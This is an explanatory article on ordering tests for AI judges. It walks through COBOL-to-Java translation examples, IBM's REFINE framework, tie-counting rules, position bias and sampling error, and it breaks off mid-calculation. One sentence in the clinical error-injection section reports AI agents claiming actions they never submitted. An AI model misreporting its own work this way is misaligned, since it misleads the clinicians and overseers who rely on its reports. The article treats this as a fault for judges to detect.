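# Ordering tests for AI judges: comparing evaluators on outputs from better and worse models

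## What an ordering test is and when it is used

An ordering test checks an automated judge without human labels. A judge, also called an evaluator, is a language model or a reward model (a model trained to rate an output's quality with a single number) that scores or compares the outputs of other models. In an ordering test, the judge scores outputs from two models, one of which the tester knows is better, and the tester counts how often the better model's output scores higher. *LaajMeter* (Amram, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) calls this the ordering experiment. Developers use it when experts are too few or too expensive to mark outputs by hand.

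Suppose a team is moving a bank's software from COBOL, a business programming language from the late 1950s, to Java. A language model translates the code one block at a time. The team keeps getting new versions of the translator and wants a judge that can detect whether each version improves on the last. It has two candidate judges, A and B, but no expert labels. It also has two translation models and knows that one is better than the other.

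This case resembles a real one. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (Froimovich, Gal and colleagues, 2025) describes the system IBM built to evaluate its own COBOL-to-Java translator. A judge marks each translation from 1 (no attempt at translation) to 7 (fully accurate and idiomatic), and project managers use the marks, along with other checks, to compare versions.

### The test in four steps

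1. Choose the models. The team takes the stronger and the weaker translator. Its grounds for calling one stronger must not come from the judges under test.
2. Run both models on the same items. An item is one input together with the two outputs it yields. Here the team picks 200 blocks of COBOL and gets back 400 pieces of Java.
3. Let each judge score the outputs, without telling it which model wrote which.
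4. Count the items on which the stronger model's output comes first. Say that judge A gives it the higher mark on 156 of the 200 items and judge B on 138. Their ordering scores are 78% and 69%.

A judge that picked at random would score about 50%. In *Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts* (2025), Fandina, Farchi and colleagues ran an ordering test on Java translations from three Llama models of different sizes.

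Step 1 deserves some suspicion because the rest of the test depends on it. One source of outside knowledge is a public benchmark. In *COBOL-Coder*, Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026) built one from 143 matched COBOL and Java programs and measured how often a model's first translation passed every test case. From COBOL to Java, 85.3% of GPT-4o's translations passed, compared with 29.4% of CodeLlama 7B's, so a team using those two models would have good reason to expect better Java from GPT-4o. But the programs come from a set of short coding exercises, so the team would be assuming that the same order holds on a bank's own code. That assumption is fairly safe with a gap this wide.

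Which model is better can also depend on the task. On the same benchmark, GPT-oss-120B scored 89.5% from COBOL to Java, against 83.9% for the specialised COBOL-Coder-14B, but only 3.9% against 34.9% from Java to COBOL. So "the better model" always means the one that is better at the task the judge will mark.

### How judges work, and how they fail

A judge can score one output at a time or choose between two outputs shown side by side. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested both formats in Romanian with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's 0-to-10 scores for faithfulness agreed with human judgements in 86% of cases, and its choices between two answers for relevance agreed in 90%. Because the criteria differ, the four-point gap is poor evidence about which format is better.

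Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give a more direct argument for comparison in *Aligning with Human Judgement*. They adjusted a judge's marks so that high and low marks came up as often as they did with human raters. If the judge had just been too generous or too harsh, this should have closed most of the gap. The average error fell from 1.62 to 1.16 points on one set of texts, but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on another. They concluded that the judge was applying a different standard from the humans, and that comparison narrows the difference. Comparison also has drawbacks. A judge may place X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, and ranking ten outputs by comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons. Neither problem arises within an item of an ordering test, because each item has only two outputs.

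Judges make mistakes whichever format they use. Froimovich and colleagues planted three faults in a Java translation to show how their checks worked. The judge gave it 5 out of 7, found one of the faults, missed the other two and reported a problem that did not exist. That is a single example, but *Beyond Blind Spots* (Fandina, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from a larger experiment at IBM. Four judges configured for production use reviewed 100 COBOL programs seeded with errors and found roughly 45% to 63% of the errors. The total number of errors was itself an estimate, made by pooling what the judge found with what a rule-based checker found. It left out errors that both missed, so the true detection rates are probably lower.

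Adding judges helps less than one might hope. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) tested a panel of 17 judges on items from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. The panel's majority verdict was wrong on about 34% of the items.

The team also can't rely on published benchmarks to choose a judge. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three public benchmarks. On JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness, agreement with the labels ranged from about 65% to 96%. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench. Because a judge's rank can differ that much between two general benchmarks, its rank on either is a weak guide to how well it will judge COBOL, so the team has to test it on COBOL.

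### Why test without labels

Meta-evaluation means evaluating a judge rather than the models it judges. The standard method compares the judge's labels with experts' labels on the same set of outputs. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) distinguishes agreement on individual labels from agreement on the ranking of whole systems. The reference ranking of systems is called the gold ranking, and it can come from human votes or from answers that a program can check.

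Labels also help a team decide whether a judge is good enough. *Judge's Verdict*, a 2025 comparison of 54 judges on 1,994 samples, first tested whether a judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.80 or above, and 36 judges passed. It then tested whether the judge agreed with the human annotators about as closely as a typical annotator would, and 23 did. An ordering test provides no such standard, which is one reason to prefer labels wherever a team can get them.

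Checking a judge against expert labels is often too expensive. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) put the price of an expert oncologist's labelling at up to $500 an hour, for tasks that can take several hours each. They also point out that people adopt judges to save on human marking, but checking the judge requires human marking again. Their own method, which selects the outputs most worth labelling, cut the number of labels needed by about a third, so most of the labelling still has to be done.

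COBOL evaluation is limited by a shortage of experts as much as by a shortage of money. Dau and colleagues wanted experienced developers to rank translations, and recruited three from their own network, one of whom had one to three years' experience. Disagreement matters more with so few experts. *Thomson* (2026) calls domain experts an "expensive, low-throughput resource" and warns that inconsistent annotations make the check on a judge unreliable, however good the judge is.

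Froimovich and colleagues considered three ways to check translated code without experts, and each has a problem. No general procedure can prove that two programs are equivalent. Comparing each translation with a reference answer fails because many different Java methods can be correct. Running the code works in principle, but the translator handles one block at a time and tests usually need a whole program. If a program has ten blocks and each translation is right 90% of the time, all ten are right only about 35% of the time, and a failed run does not show which block is at fault.

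The remaining shortcut is to check one judge against another. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested this on 23 pairs of systems for which human votes showed a clear winner. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each matched the human winner on 22 pairs. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion on only 14 and was right on seven of those. Requiring Luna to agree with either of the other judges removed most of its errors but left a conclusion on just eight of the 23 pairs. The two better judges were wrong about the same pair, so comparing them would not have revealed the mistake. Without labels, a team would not know whether its judge was accurate. An ordering test at least checks the judge against independent knowledge of which model is better.

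### Better on average and better on this item

The team knows that one model is better on average across a whole task, but this doesn't establish that its output is better on any particular item. The test still marks the judge on individual items, as though every output from the better model were the better output.

Ten items are enough to show the gap. Suppose a perfectly reliable expert had marked both translations of each on the seven-point scale:

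| Item | Stronger model | Weaker model | Better output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | stronger |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | stronger |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | stronger |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | stronger |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | weaker |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | stronger |
| 7 | 7 | 4 | stronger |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | weaker |
| 9 | 5 | 2 | stronger |
| 10 | 6 | 7 | weaker |

The stronger model averages 5.5 on this task and the weaker one 4.3. The model distance is the difference in their true average quality, here 1.2 points. A pair of models is called near if this distance is small and far if it is large.

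Items 5, 8 and 10 are reversals, meaning that the weaker model wrote the better translation. A judge that made no mistakes would rank the weaker model's translation first on all three, so its ordering score would be 70%. This score is called the ceiling for this pair of models.

"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading word, because a judge can score above it. A judge that always put the stronger model first would score 100% but be wrong on three items out of ten. Mistakes can also cancel out. A judge that was wrong only on items 4 and 8 would lose a point on one and gain an undeserved point on the other, so it would score 70%, the same as a judge that made no mistakes.

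In real data too, a judge can be unreliable on single items and still order models well, because errors that fall in both directions tend to average out. Han and Kim measured how well judges matched individual human votes using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.27, though part of the low kappa may be due to the voters, since each item had only one user's vote. Yet its ranking of nine systems was close to the human one, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) found the same pattern among judges of mathematical reasoning. Averaging does not give every judge an accurate ranking, however, and Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of only 0.17.

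### From strength to chances of winning

The usual way to connect an overall difference between models with results on single items is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each competitor *i* a strength, θ<sub>i</sub>, and derives the chance of winning from the difference in strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\theta_i-\theta_j))}$$

If the stronger translator has a strength of 1.25 and the weaker one 0.40, the difference is 0.85. Since exp(−0.85) is about 0.43, the stronger model's chance of winning an item is 1/1.43, or about 0.70. It should therefore win seven items in ten, as it did in the table. Only the difference matters, so strengths of 5.25 and 4.40 would give the same answer. Equal strengths give a chance of 0.50, and doubling the difference to 1.70 raises the chance to about 0.85, so each further increase in the difference raises the chance by less.

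In practice, people start with a record of wins and use the formula to estimate the strengths that best explain it. Han and Kim did this once with the human votes and once with each judge's verdicts, then compared the rankings. The meaning of "beats" depends on the record. If the wins reflect true quality, the probability is the expected ceiling for that pair. If the wins are a judge's verdicts, the probability is the rate at which that judge puts *i* first, which already includes the effect of the judge's errors.

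### One percentage, two unknowns

An ordering score depends on both how good the judge is and how far apart the models are, so judges of different quality can get the same score. On 200 items from a near pair with a ceiling of 70%, an error-free judge would score 70%. A judge that orders only three in four pairs of outputs correctly would get the same score on 200 items from a far pair with a ceiling of 90%. It would be right on 135 of the 180 items where the stronger model's output is better. It would also be wrong on 5 of the 20 reversals, and those errors count in its favour, bringing the total to 140 out of 200. For the team's two candidates, A's 78% and B's 69% come from the same models and the same items, so model distance can't explain the gap between them. Whether 78% is good enough depends on the ceiling, and the team doesn't have the expert labels it would need to count the reversals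 directly.

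## Producing outputs whose quality order is known

For each item of an ordering test, a team can take one output from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, or it can take a good output and deliberately make a worse version of it. Outputs from real models contain natural mistakes, but the stronger model sometimes writes the worse output. Damaging an output on purpose makes the order more certain, but the result may not resemble anything a model would write.

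Fandina and colleagues used both approaches in REFINE, IBM's framework for choosing among candidate judges. REFINE produces a good, a medium and a poor output for each input and checks whether a judge scores them in that order.

### Models of different sizes

The simplest method is to give the same input to a large and a small model from one family. For COBOL-to-Java translation, Fandina and colleagues used Llama models with 70 billion, 3 billion and 1 billion parameters, the usual measure of a model's size. Testers expect the larger model's output to be better because larger models in a family generally do better. Small models often write Java that won't parse, keep COBOL calls or leave out unusual cases. The method's main advantage is that real translators make these mistakes too. The quality gap is harder to control, because testers can only choose among the sizes developers have released.

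The rule is less reliable for single items. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, trained a model on pairs of responses and always marked the larger model's response as the better one. They call size a "noisy proxy" for quality within any one pair. Training on pairs from three families of models, including a 3B and a 1B Llama, still raised the trained model's average score on reasoning tests by 6.8 points. This suggests that the order tends to hold across many items, though it may fail on any one of them. For questions that required searching for information, the researchers also discarded badly formatted responses from the larger models but kept those from the smaller ones, which should make the order more reliable.

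### Successive versions of one model

A team that keeps releasing new versions of a translator already has pairs of outputs to test a judge on. In the IBM system that Froimovich and colleagues describe, every version translates the same fixed set of COBOL paragraphs, and a database stores the results. These translations contain the mistakes the judge will have to mark. To widen the quality gap, the team can pair outputs from the latest version with those from a much older one.

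The expected order is the weak point, because often the only evidence that a new version is better is that its developers meant it to be. The team may want the judge in order to find out whether they succeeded. If the judge disagrees with the expected order, the order may be wrong rather than the judge.

A series of versions can improve steadily even though many items get worse at each release. Amram and colleagues simulated a series in which every item's score, on a scale from 0 to 30, moves up or down by one point at each release while the average rises by half a point. Away from the ends of the scale, 75% of items must then improve and 25% must get worse, since 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The 25% follows from how they set up the simulation, so it doesn't measure real releases.

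### A decoder that picks less likely words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and a procedure called the decoder picks one. A tester can get worse output from the same model by changing the decoder. A crude way to do this is to raise the temperature setting, which makes the decoder pick unlikely tokens more often.

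Fandina and colleagues wrote a decoder called DeQrease for finer control. It works in two stages:

1. It copies the opening of a good output unchanged.
2. It continues from there, considering only the *k* likeliest tokens at each step and shifting probability towards the lower-ranked ones among them.

The tester can adjust the length of the copied opening, the value of *k* and the temperature. A shorter opening gives a worse result.

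DeQrease was applied to summaries of COBOL programs. Llama 3 405B wrote the good summaries, and Granite 8B, a much smaller IBM model, wrote the damaged continuations. At first, the medium summary kept the first 70% of the good one, and the poor summary kept the first 40%. The quality order is fairly secure because the poor summary keeps less of the good text than the medium one does.

The flaws look less natural. In the published example, the program being summarized finds connected groups of points in a graph. The medium summary begins well, then drifts into broken English about how well COBOL suits this kind of job. The poor summary gets variables wrong and misdescribes what the program does. An ordinary model's summary doesn't usually start well and then lapse into broken English. A judge could also rank these examples by their English without checking them against the code.

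### Inserted errors

The most direct method is to add errors to a good output, so the altered version is known to be worse. The tester controls the quality gap by choosing how many errors to add and how serious they are. Both versions also come from the same source, so the judge can't use a model's style as a clue.

Fandina and colleagues produced outputs with a known quality order for a task in which a model writes COBOL from English instructions. They took 4,208 paragraphs of code from a client's application and had a language model write matching instructions. They kept only pairs that two Llama-based judges gave full marks, and ended up with 300. Llama 3 405B then added two errors to each program to make a medium-quality version, and changed half the names in that version to make a poor one.

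The prompt suggested errors such as writing PERFROM for the COBOL command PERFORM, or removing the statement that closes a block. Programmers make typos like PERFROM, but a language model is unlikely to. A judge good at spotting typos could do well on such items and still miss the logic errors that a real code generator produces.

### IBM's test of 12 judges

REFINE's 12 candidates came from six models with two prompts each: three Llama models, two DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium. Every candidate marked outputs from 1 to 7. For each input, Fandina and colleagues scored a judge by the share of pairs of outputs that it put in the right order. With *n* quality levels, that share is:

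$$\text{share} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} [m_i > m_j]$$

Here *m*<sub>1</sub> is the judge's mark for the best output and *m*<sub>n</sub> its mark for the worst. The square bracket equals 1 if the better output has the higher mark and 0 otherwise. With three levels there are three pairs. A judge that gives marks of 6, 4 and 4, from best to worst, ranks the first output above the other two but ties those two, so it scores 2/3. The alignment score is the average over all inputs. With only two levels, it is the ordering score written as a fraction, with ties counted as failures.

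Random marks without ties would again average 0.5, but a fairly poor judge can score much higher, because one of the three pairs compares the best output with the worst. A judge that always gets that pair right but ranks the medium output first, second or third at random will get each of the other two pairs right two times in three. Its alignment score will be (1 + 2/3 + 2/3)/3, or about 0.78.

Fandina and colleagues show each candidate's score in bar charts and give figures in the text only for the overall benefit. Choosing judges this way raised alignment from below 0.7 to above 0.9 on some tasks. Llama 3.2 3B failed on all three tasks. DeepSeek Coder did badly on summaries and translation, even though it specialises in code. Most of the other candidates had similar scores, so one round of testing could eliminate weak judges but not pick the best.

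They therefore ran a second round on the summaries with smaller differences in quality. (Whether a team should want small differences depends on what it will use the judge for.) The medium summary now kept 80% of the good one's length and the poor summary 60%. On a 100-point scale, the mean gaps changed as follows:

| | Good to medium | Medium to poor |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 11.82 | 18.40 |
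| Second round | 7.31 | 13.01 |

The three best candidates from the first round were Llama 3 405B, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek-V3. All three did worse on the new summaries and remained hard to tell apart. The team then rewrote their prompt based on the mistakes, and two of the three improved.

Part of that improvement may come from the marking scale. A gap of 7.31 points out of 100 is about 0.44 of a point on a scale from 1 to 7, so a judge that gives whole marks will often tie the good and medium summaries and lose credit. The original prompts specified a score between 1 and 7. The new prompt specified a score between 1.0 and 7.0 and listed a percentage to deduct for each fault. This allows marks such as 6.6 and 6.2, which would break many ties even if the judge were no better at interpreting the code.

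### What the filter removed

Before testing the candidates, REFINE checks the intended order by having language models score every output in two directions. For a translation from COBOL to Java, one score reflects how well the Java matches the COBOL, and the other treats the original COBOL as a translation of the Java. REFINE averages the two scores and keeps a set of three outputs, called a triplet, only if the average never rises from a better level to a worse one.

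| Task | How the worse outputs arose | Triplets before | Triplets kept | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COBOL to Java | smaller models | 241 | 174 | 28% |
| Summaries, first round | altered decoder | 285 | 147 | 48% |
| Summaries, second round | altered decoder | 285 | 138 | 52% |
| Instructions to COBOL | inserted errors | 300 | 234 | 22% |

In the translation task, the best model had 70 times as many parameters as the worst, yet the filter rejected 67 of the 241 triplets. In each of those, at least one smaller model's translation scored higher than the next larger model's. This is strong evidence against assuming that the larger model produces the better translation for every item.

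The 67 rejections are not a count of reversals, because a rejection can come from either of two comparisons and the filter makes mistakes. The 3B and 1B models probably reversed order more often than the 70B and 3B models did. With inserted errors, real reversals should be rare, because each worse version is a damaged copy of the one before. The filter still rejected 66 of those 300 triplets, so either the damage often did no harm or the filter often failed to notice it. Both are plausible. Damage does no harm, for instance, when a model changes a name everywhere it appears, because the program still runs as before.

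Filtering also makes the remaining test easier. In the earlier ten-item example, a perfect filter would remove the three reversals. On the other seven items, the averages would be 6.0 and 3.7, so the gap would grow from 1.2 to 2.3 points and the ceiling would rise from 70% to 100%, even though neither model had changed. A judge's score on the filtered items therefore measures how well it handles clear cases, but a team comparing two real translators also needs it to handle unclear ones.

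The same selection affects the gaps that Fandina and colleagues report, because they calculated these gaps from the filter's scores on triplets that had already passed it. The average gap in the full set of summaries must have been smaller.

### Filtering with the models under test

Llama 3 405B did all the filtering for the translation task and shared the filtering with Mistral Medium on the other two tasks. Both models were also candidates, and both reached the final three on summaries. The filter gives them an advantage because it removes items they get wrong.

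Suppose 200 items are all ordered correctly and the filter wrongly rejects 20 of them. Judge A uses the same model as the filter and makes the same 20 mistakes, while judge B makes 20 mistakes on other items. Both would score 90% on the full set, but on the 180 items that survive, A scores 100% and B scores 89%. This is an extreme case, since a different prompt and scale would change some of A's mistakes, but any overlap helps A. The bias did not fully determine IBM's results, since DeepSeek-V3 had no part in the filtering and still reached the final three.

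The second round on summaries brought the judges even closer to the filter. The rewritten prompt repeats the filter's list of faults and deductions almost word for word, with percentages instead of points. A judge given the filter's instructions will agree more with the filter's order, whether or not that order is right.

Another weakness is that the filter allows ties but the test penalizes them. A triplet with filter scores of 80, 80 and 55 stays in the set. A judge that agreed with this ranking and gave marks of 6, 6 and 4 would score only 0.67 on it, because the test requires the first output to beat the second. Fandina and colleagues require this so that a judge can't get a perfect score by giving every output the same mark. Their filter has no such safeguard and would keep every triplet if it gave every output the same score.

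They defend the filter on the grounds that it is about ten times as sensitive as the candidates, and so can assess quality independently of any particular candidate. The claim has some merit, because a 100-point scale, detailed instructions and two directions of scoring should all help a model register differences that a single mark out of 7 would hide. But greater sensitivity won't correct a mistake about what the code does. Froimovich and colleagues warn that language models often know too little about CICS, the IBM transaction system that many COBOL programs call. A model with that gap will misjudge such a program on either scale. Amram and colleagues, whose team overlaps with REFINE's, describe using one language model to check another as "tempting but flawed".

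A team can reduce the problem by keeping the filter's models out of the candidates and by asking an expert to review a sample of the rejected items. It can also give the filter a narrower task. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a test of how well automated evaluation catches medical errors, has a language model check that each inserted error is of the intended type, could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and fits the surrounding text. Clinicians and ordinary software provide further checks, so the quality order doesn't depend on the model alone.

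### Error-injection tests with outside checks

Researchers were testing judges with inserted errors before REFINE. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo damage good answers in 22 ways, from spelling mistakes to wrong formulas. Human reviewers counted an altered answer as damaged only if it deserved a lower score. On average, the five judges, all now old, missed more than half of the damage. Sometimes a judge described the error in its explanation but still didn't lower the score.

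Of the 2,400 altered answers, 516 had only harmless changes, such as a faithful paraphrase. These serve as controls, because without them a judge that marked down any altered text would look excellent. REFINE has no such controls, so its inserted-error task can't rule out that a judge is simply marking down altered text.

For code, tests that run the program can replace much of the human checking. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, graded programs from 0 to 5 by how much work they would need before release. They wrote 45 rules for damaging a program, each with a maximum grade for the damaged version. Replacing clear names with single letters limits a program to 4, while an off-by-one error limits it to 2. Programs meant to earn 3 or 4 had to pass all their tests, and those meant to earn 1 or 2 had to fail at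 least one.

Running the tests separates working programs from broken ones, but it doesn't distinguish grade 1 from grade 2 or grade 3 from grade 4. An experienced programmer therefore reviewed all 1,962 programs and left 73% of the planned grades unchanged. The review took about 25 seconds per program, partly because the tests had already shown whether the code worked. A team translating single COBOL paragraphs usually lacks such tests, so its experts would need longer.

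Formal mathematics allows even firmer checks. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) pairs correct and incorrect proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. For four of the five kinds of error, the Lean checker confirmed that one proof was valid and the other was not. Some of the wrong proofs started from real failed attempts by theorem-proving models, which made the errors more natural.

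Even though the quality order was known, the results varied widely with the kind of error. The judge CompassJudger-14B chose the correct proof every time when the alternative was Python code, but only 2% of the time when the alternative was a long, elaborate and wrong proof. A choice counted only if the judge made it again when the two options swapped positions. A tester could make this judge look good or bad just by changing the mix of errors.

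Testers usually choose the mix of error types for convenience. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took 193 correct records of tasks in a simulated hospital system and made 416 copies with one error each. Six of the eight error types had 60 copies each. In the original runs by AI agents, the most common faults were missing laboratory checks, incorrect orders and actions that the agent reported but never submitted. Ghafouri measured how much more often a judge flagged a faulty copy than its correct original. Across six judges, the average difference was between 0.83 and 0.93 for errors in patient identity, doses, units and codes, but only 0.45 for misreported clinical values. An overall score therefore depends on how often each error type appears in the test, and it will predict performance on real work only if the proportions there are similar.

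An inserted error must also be visible in what the judge reads. When Ghafouri showed the judges only an agent's final answer, they couldn't detect errors that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct records as faulty. Similarly, if a judge sees only one COBOL paragraph translated into Java, and the inserted error matters only because of code elsewhere in the program, a wrong verdict doesn't measure how well the judge reads Java.

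## Scoring the test: ties, presentation order and sampling error

Once a judge has marked both outputs on every item, the tester turns the marks into a percentage. Ties complicate this, and a judge that gives whole-number marks from 1 to 7 will produce many of them.

Suppose a judge marks 100 items. It gives the stronger model's output the higher mark on 50 of them, gives equal marks on 30 and gives the weaker model's output the higher mark on 20. Its ordering score depends on what a tie is worth:

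| Counting rule | Credit for a tie | This judge | A judge that gives every output the same mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Half credit | ½ | 65% | 50% |
| Weak | 1 | 80% | 100% |

The last column shows the danger of the weak rule, which counts a tie as a win. Fandina and colleagues avoided this by counting only strict wins. Amram and colleagues use the weak rule, counting the items on which the judge "(weakly)" prefers the better model. This does no harm in their simulation because the marks include continuous random noise and almost never tie. With a real judge and a seven-point scale, the same rule would inflate the score.

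The strict rule has the opposite fault of favouring judges with finer scales. Suppose a second judge marks out of 100 and gets 60 items right, 5 tied and 35 wrong. Under the strict rule it beats the first judge by 60% to 50%, even though it makes 15 more mistakes. Under the weak rule it loses by 65% to 80%. Half credit puts the two nearly level, with 62.5% for the second judge and 65% for the first.

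A strict count, which scores ties as misses, can also make a cautious judge look incapable. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen judge pairs of answers in which one met exactly one more requirement than the other. The judge picked the better answer 94% of the time. With a stricter prompt, this fell to 50%, mostly because the judge now called ties. The same prompt stopped it from declaring winners between equally good answers. If all the misses were ties, giving half credit for them would have raised the 50% to 75%.

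Half credit gives the score a judge would get on average if a coin toss broke its ties, so a judge with no information scores 50% whether it guesses or ties. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) uses this rule and notes that the public leaderboards Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval do too. *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 comparison of ways to reduce judges' biases, argues that half credit inflates apparent agreement when the application needs a definite verdict. That is a good reason to count strictly if every tie means calling in a programmer. A team that averages marks over hundreds of COBOL blocks loses much less from a tie, so half credit suits it better. Either way, the team should publish the numbers of wins, ties and losses so that readers can work out all three scores.

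### Judges that see both outputs at once

A judge that compares two outputs side by side may favour one because of where it appears in the prompt, which is called position bias. Norman and colleagues measured it on MT-Bench by showing each pair in both orders and checking how far the first slot's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B.

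A judge's bias may change from one task to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points in that study, but on the summaries used in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the second slot in both orders on 794 samples and the first slot in both orders on one.

Swapping the two answers exposes position bias that repeating the question in the same order does not. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, gave four small judges 100 pairs from JudgeBench twice in the same order, and no verdict changed. When they swapped the answers, between 19 and 47 verdicts changed, depending on the judge. Larger judges change fewer verdicts, but they still change some. Among the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested this way, the median rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in an earlier paper also called *Judging the Judges*, found that position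 bias depends strongly on the quality gap between the two answers and only weakly on their length.

In an ordering test, position bias can greatly distort a judge's score if the stronger model's output always comes first. For example, a judge might pick the stronger model's output in both orders on 60 items out of 100, the weaker model's in both orders on 10, and whichever output comes first on the other 30. That judge would score 90% if the stronger model's output always came first and 60% if it always came second.

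The usual remedy is to ask in both orders. The tester then needs a rule for verdicts that flip:

- *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) records a win only when both orders agree, which gives this judge 60%.
- *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) records a flipped verdict as a tie. The score is then 60%, 75% or 90%, depending on the rule for ties.

Half credit, which gives 75%, is the same as scoring each order separately and taking the average. Under this rule, a judge that picks the stronger model in one order and calls a tie in the other gets ¾, the average of 1 and ½. Results from Shaik and colleagues support giving half credit for flipped verdicts. On those pairs, the judges' first answer was right only 47% to 51% of the time, about the same as a coin toss, compared with 60% to 69% on the other pairs.

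Requiring agreement in both orders is a reasonable choice for a cautious team, but it lowers the score expected from guessing. A judge that guesses independently each time will pick the stronger model in both orders on only 25% of items, so a score of 50% under that rule is well above chance.

How the tester extracts the verdict also matters. One method that takes little compute is to compare the probabilities the judge gives the two possible answers as its first token, without letting it write anything. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three Qwen judges often weren't ready to answer at that point. On 924 pairs where this happened, the forced answer flipped 90% of the time when the order changed, compared with 48% when the judge could write out its reasoning first. Nearly all the flips came from the judge choosing whichever output was shown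 first both times.

A judge allowed to write freely may not produce a readable verdict. In one of Ayyagari's pilot tests, about 24% of one judge's verdicts were unreadable because its answers ran past the length limit. Ayyagari then required a structured answer, with an explanation followed by a verdict, and almost all the failures disappeared. A tester who still gets missing verdicts should report how many there were, since dropping them could remove the hardest items.

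### Verdicts that change on a rerun

Some judges give different verdicts when given the same prompt repeatedly. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority verdict. The medians for the two judges were lower, at 4% and 6%, but about 28% of pairs had a rate above 20%.

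This was a hard test because Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality and left the temperature at 1. The order of the answers also varied between runs, so the 13.6% includes some position bias. At temperature 0, the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

Ayyagari ran four larger judges ten times each at temperature 0 and counted how often two runs disagreed. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 9.7% on AlpacaEval. These figures aren't directly comparable with Yagubyan's. If a judge splits nine to one over ten runs, 10% of its verdicts go against the majority, but 20% of the pairs of runs disagree.

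Most of the flips came from a minority of items. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave different verdicts across runs on only 12.5% of its Arena-Hard comparisons, and on those about 40% of pairs of runs disagreed. Because the changes went in both directions, they mostly cancelled out in the totals. No model went from beating the leaderboard's reference model to losing to it, or the reverse, under any of the four judges.

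Yagubyan estimates that it takes 11 runs for the majority verdict to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time. That many runs may be worthwhile when a single verdict matters, but in an ordering test only the total matters, and repetition can't correct a judge that misreads the code the same way every time.

### Several items in one prompt

To save money, testers sometimes ask a judge to mark many outputs in one prompt, but the marks can then affect each other. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three judges accept or reject 30 research proposals in 200 differently shuffled batches. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came straight after a rejection and 66.6% of those after an acceptance. The other two judges showed a similar pattern.

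Shuffling spreads this effect around but doesn't make every comparison safe. Li and Ding simulated two groups of items with the same average quality, one of which varied much more than the other. They compared the groups' acceptance rates using a test that should have had a 5% false-positive rate. The actual rate was 18.1% with 30 batches and 54.9% with 150. Acceptance rates don't rise in a straight line with quality, so a difference in spread looked like a difference in average quality, and more data made this error more likely. An ordering test compares outputs within each item, so it doesn't have exactly this problem, but giving each item its own prompt is still the simplest precaution.

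### How far chance can move the score

Even a perfectly steady judge would get a different score on a different sample of items. If the items are independent and there are no ties, the standard error of an ordering score *p* on *n* items is:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 80% on 100 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 72% to 88%. Amram and colleagues describe 100 items as typical of the benchmarks they use for evaluating models, so intervals this wide are probably common. Halving the width takes four times as many items.

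When ties get half credit, the standard error is the standard deviation of the items' scores (1, ½ or 0) divided by √*n*. For the judge with 50 wins, 30 ties and 20 losses, that gives 3.9 points. The formula above would give 4.8, because it assumes that every item scores either 0 or 1.

More items usually help more than more runs. Suppose a judge scores 80% on 100 items and two runs disagree on 5% of them, roughly the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The variance per item is 0.16, of which randomness between runs contributes 0.025, half the disagreement rate. Averaging an unlimited number of runs on the same 100 items would remove that part and reduce the standard error from 4.0 to 3.7 points. Running the judge once on 200 items would reduce it to 2.8. In Ayyagari's data, too, the choice of prompts contributed much more to the uncertainty between neighbouring places on a leaderboard than the judge's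 inconsistency did.

Differences between judges are harder to establish than single scores. Suppose one judge's true ordering score is 80% and another's is 75%, and each marks its own separate set of items. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of items each judge needs is:

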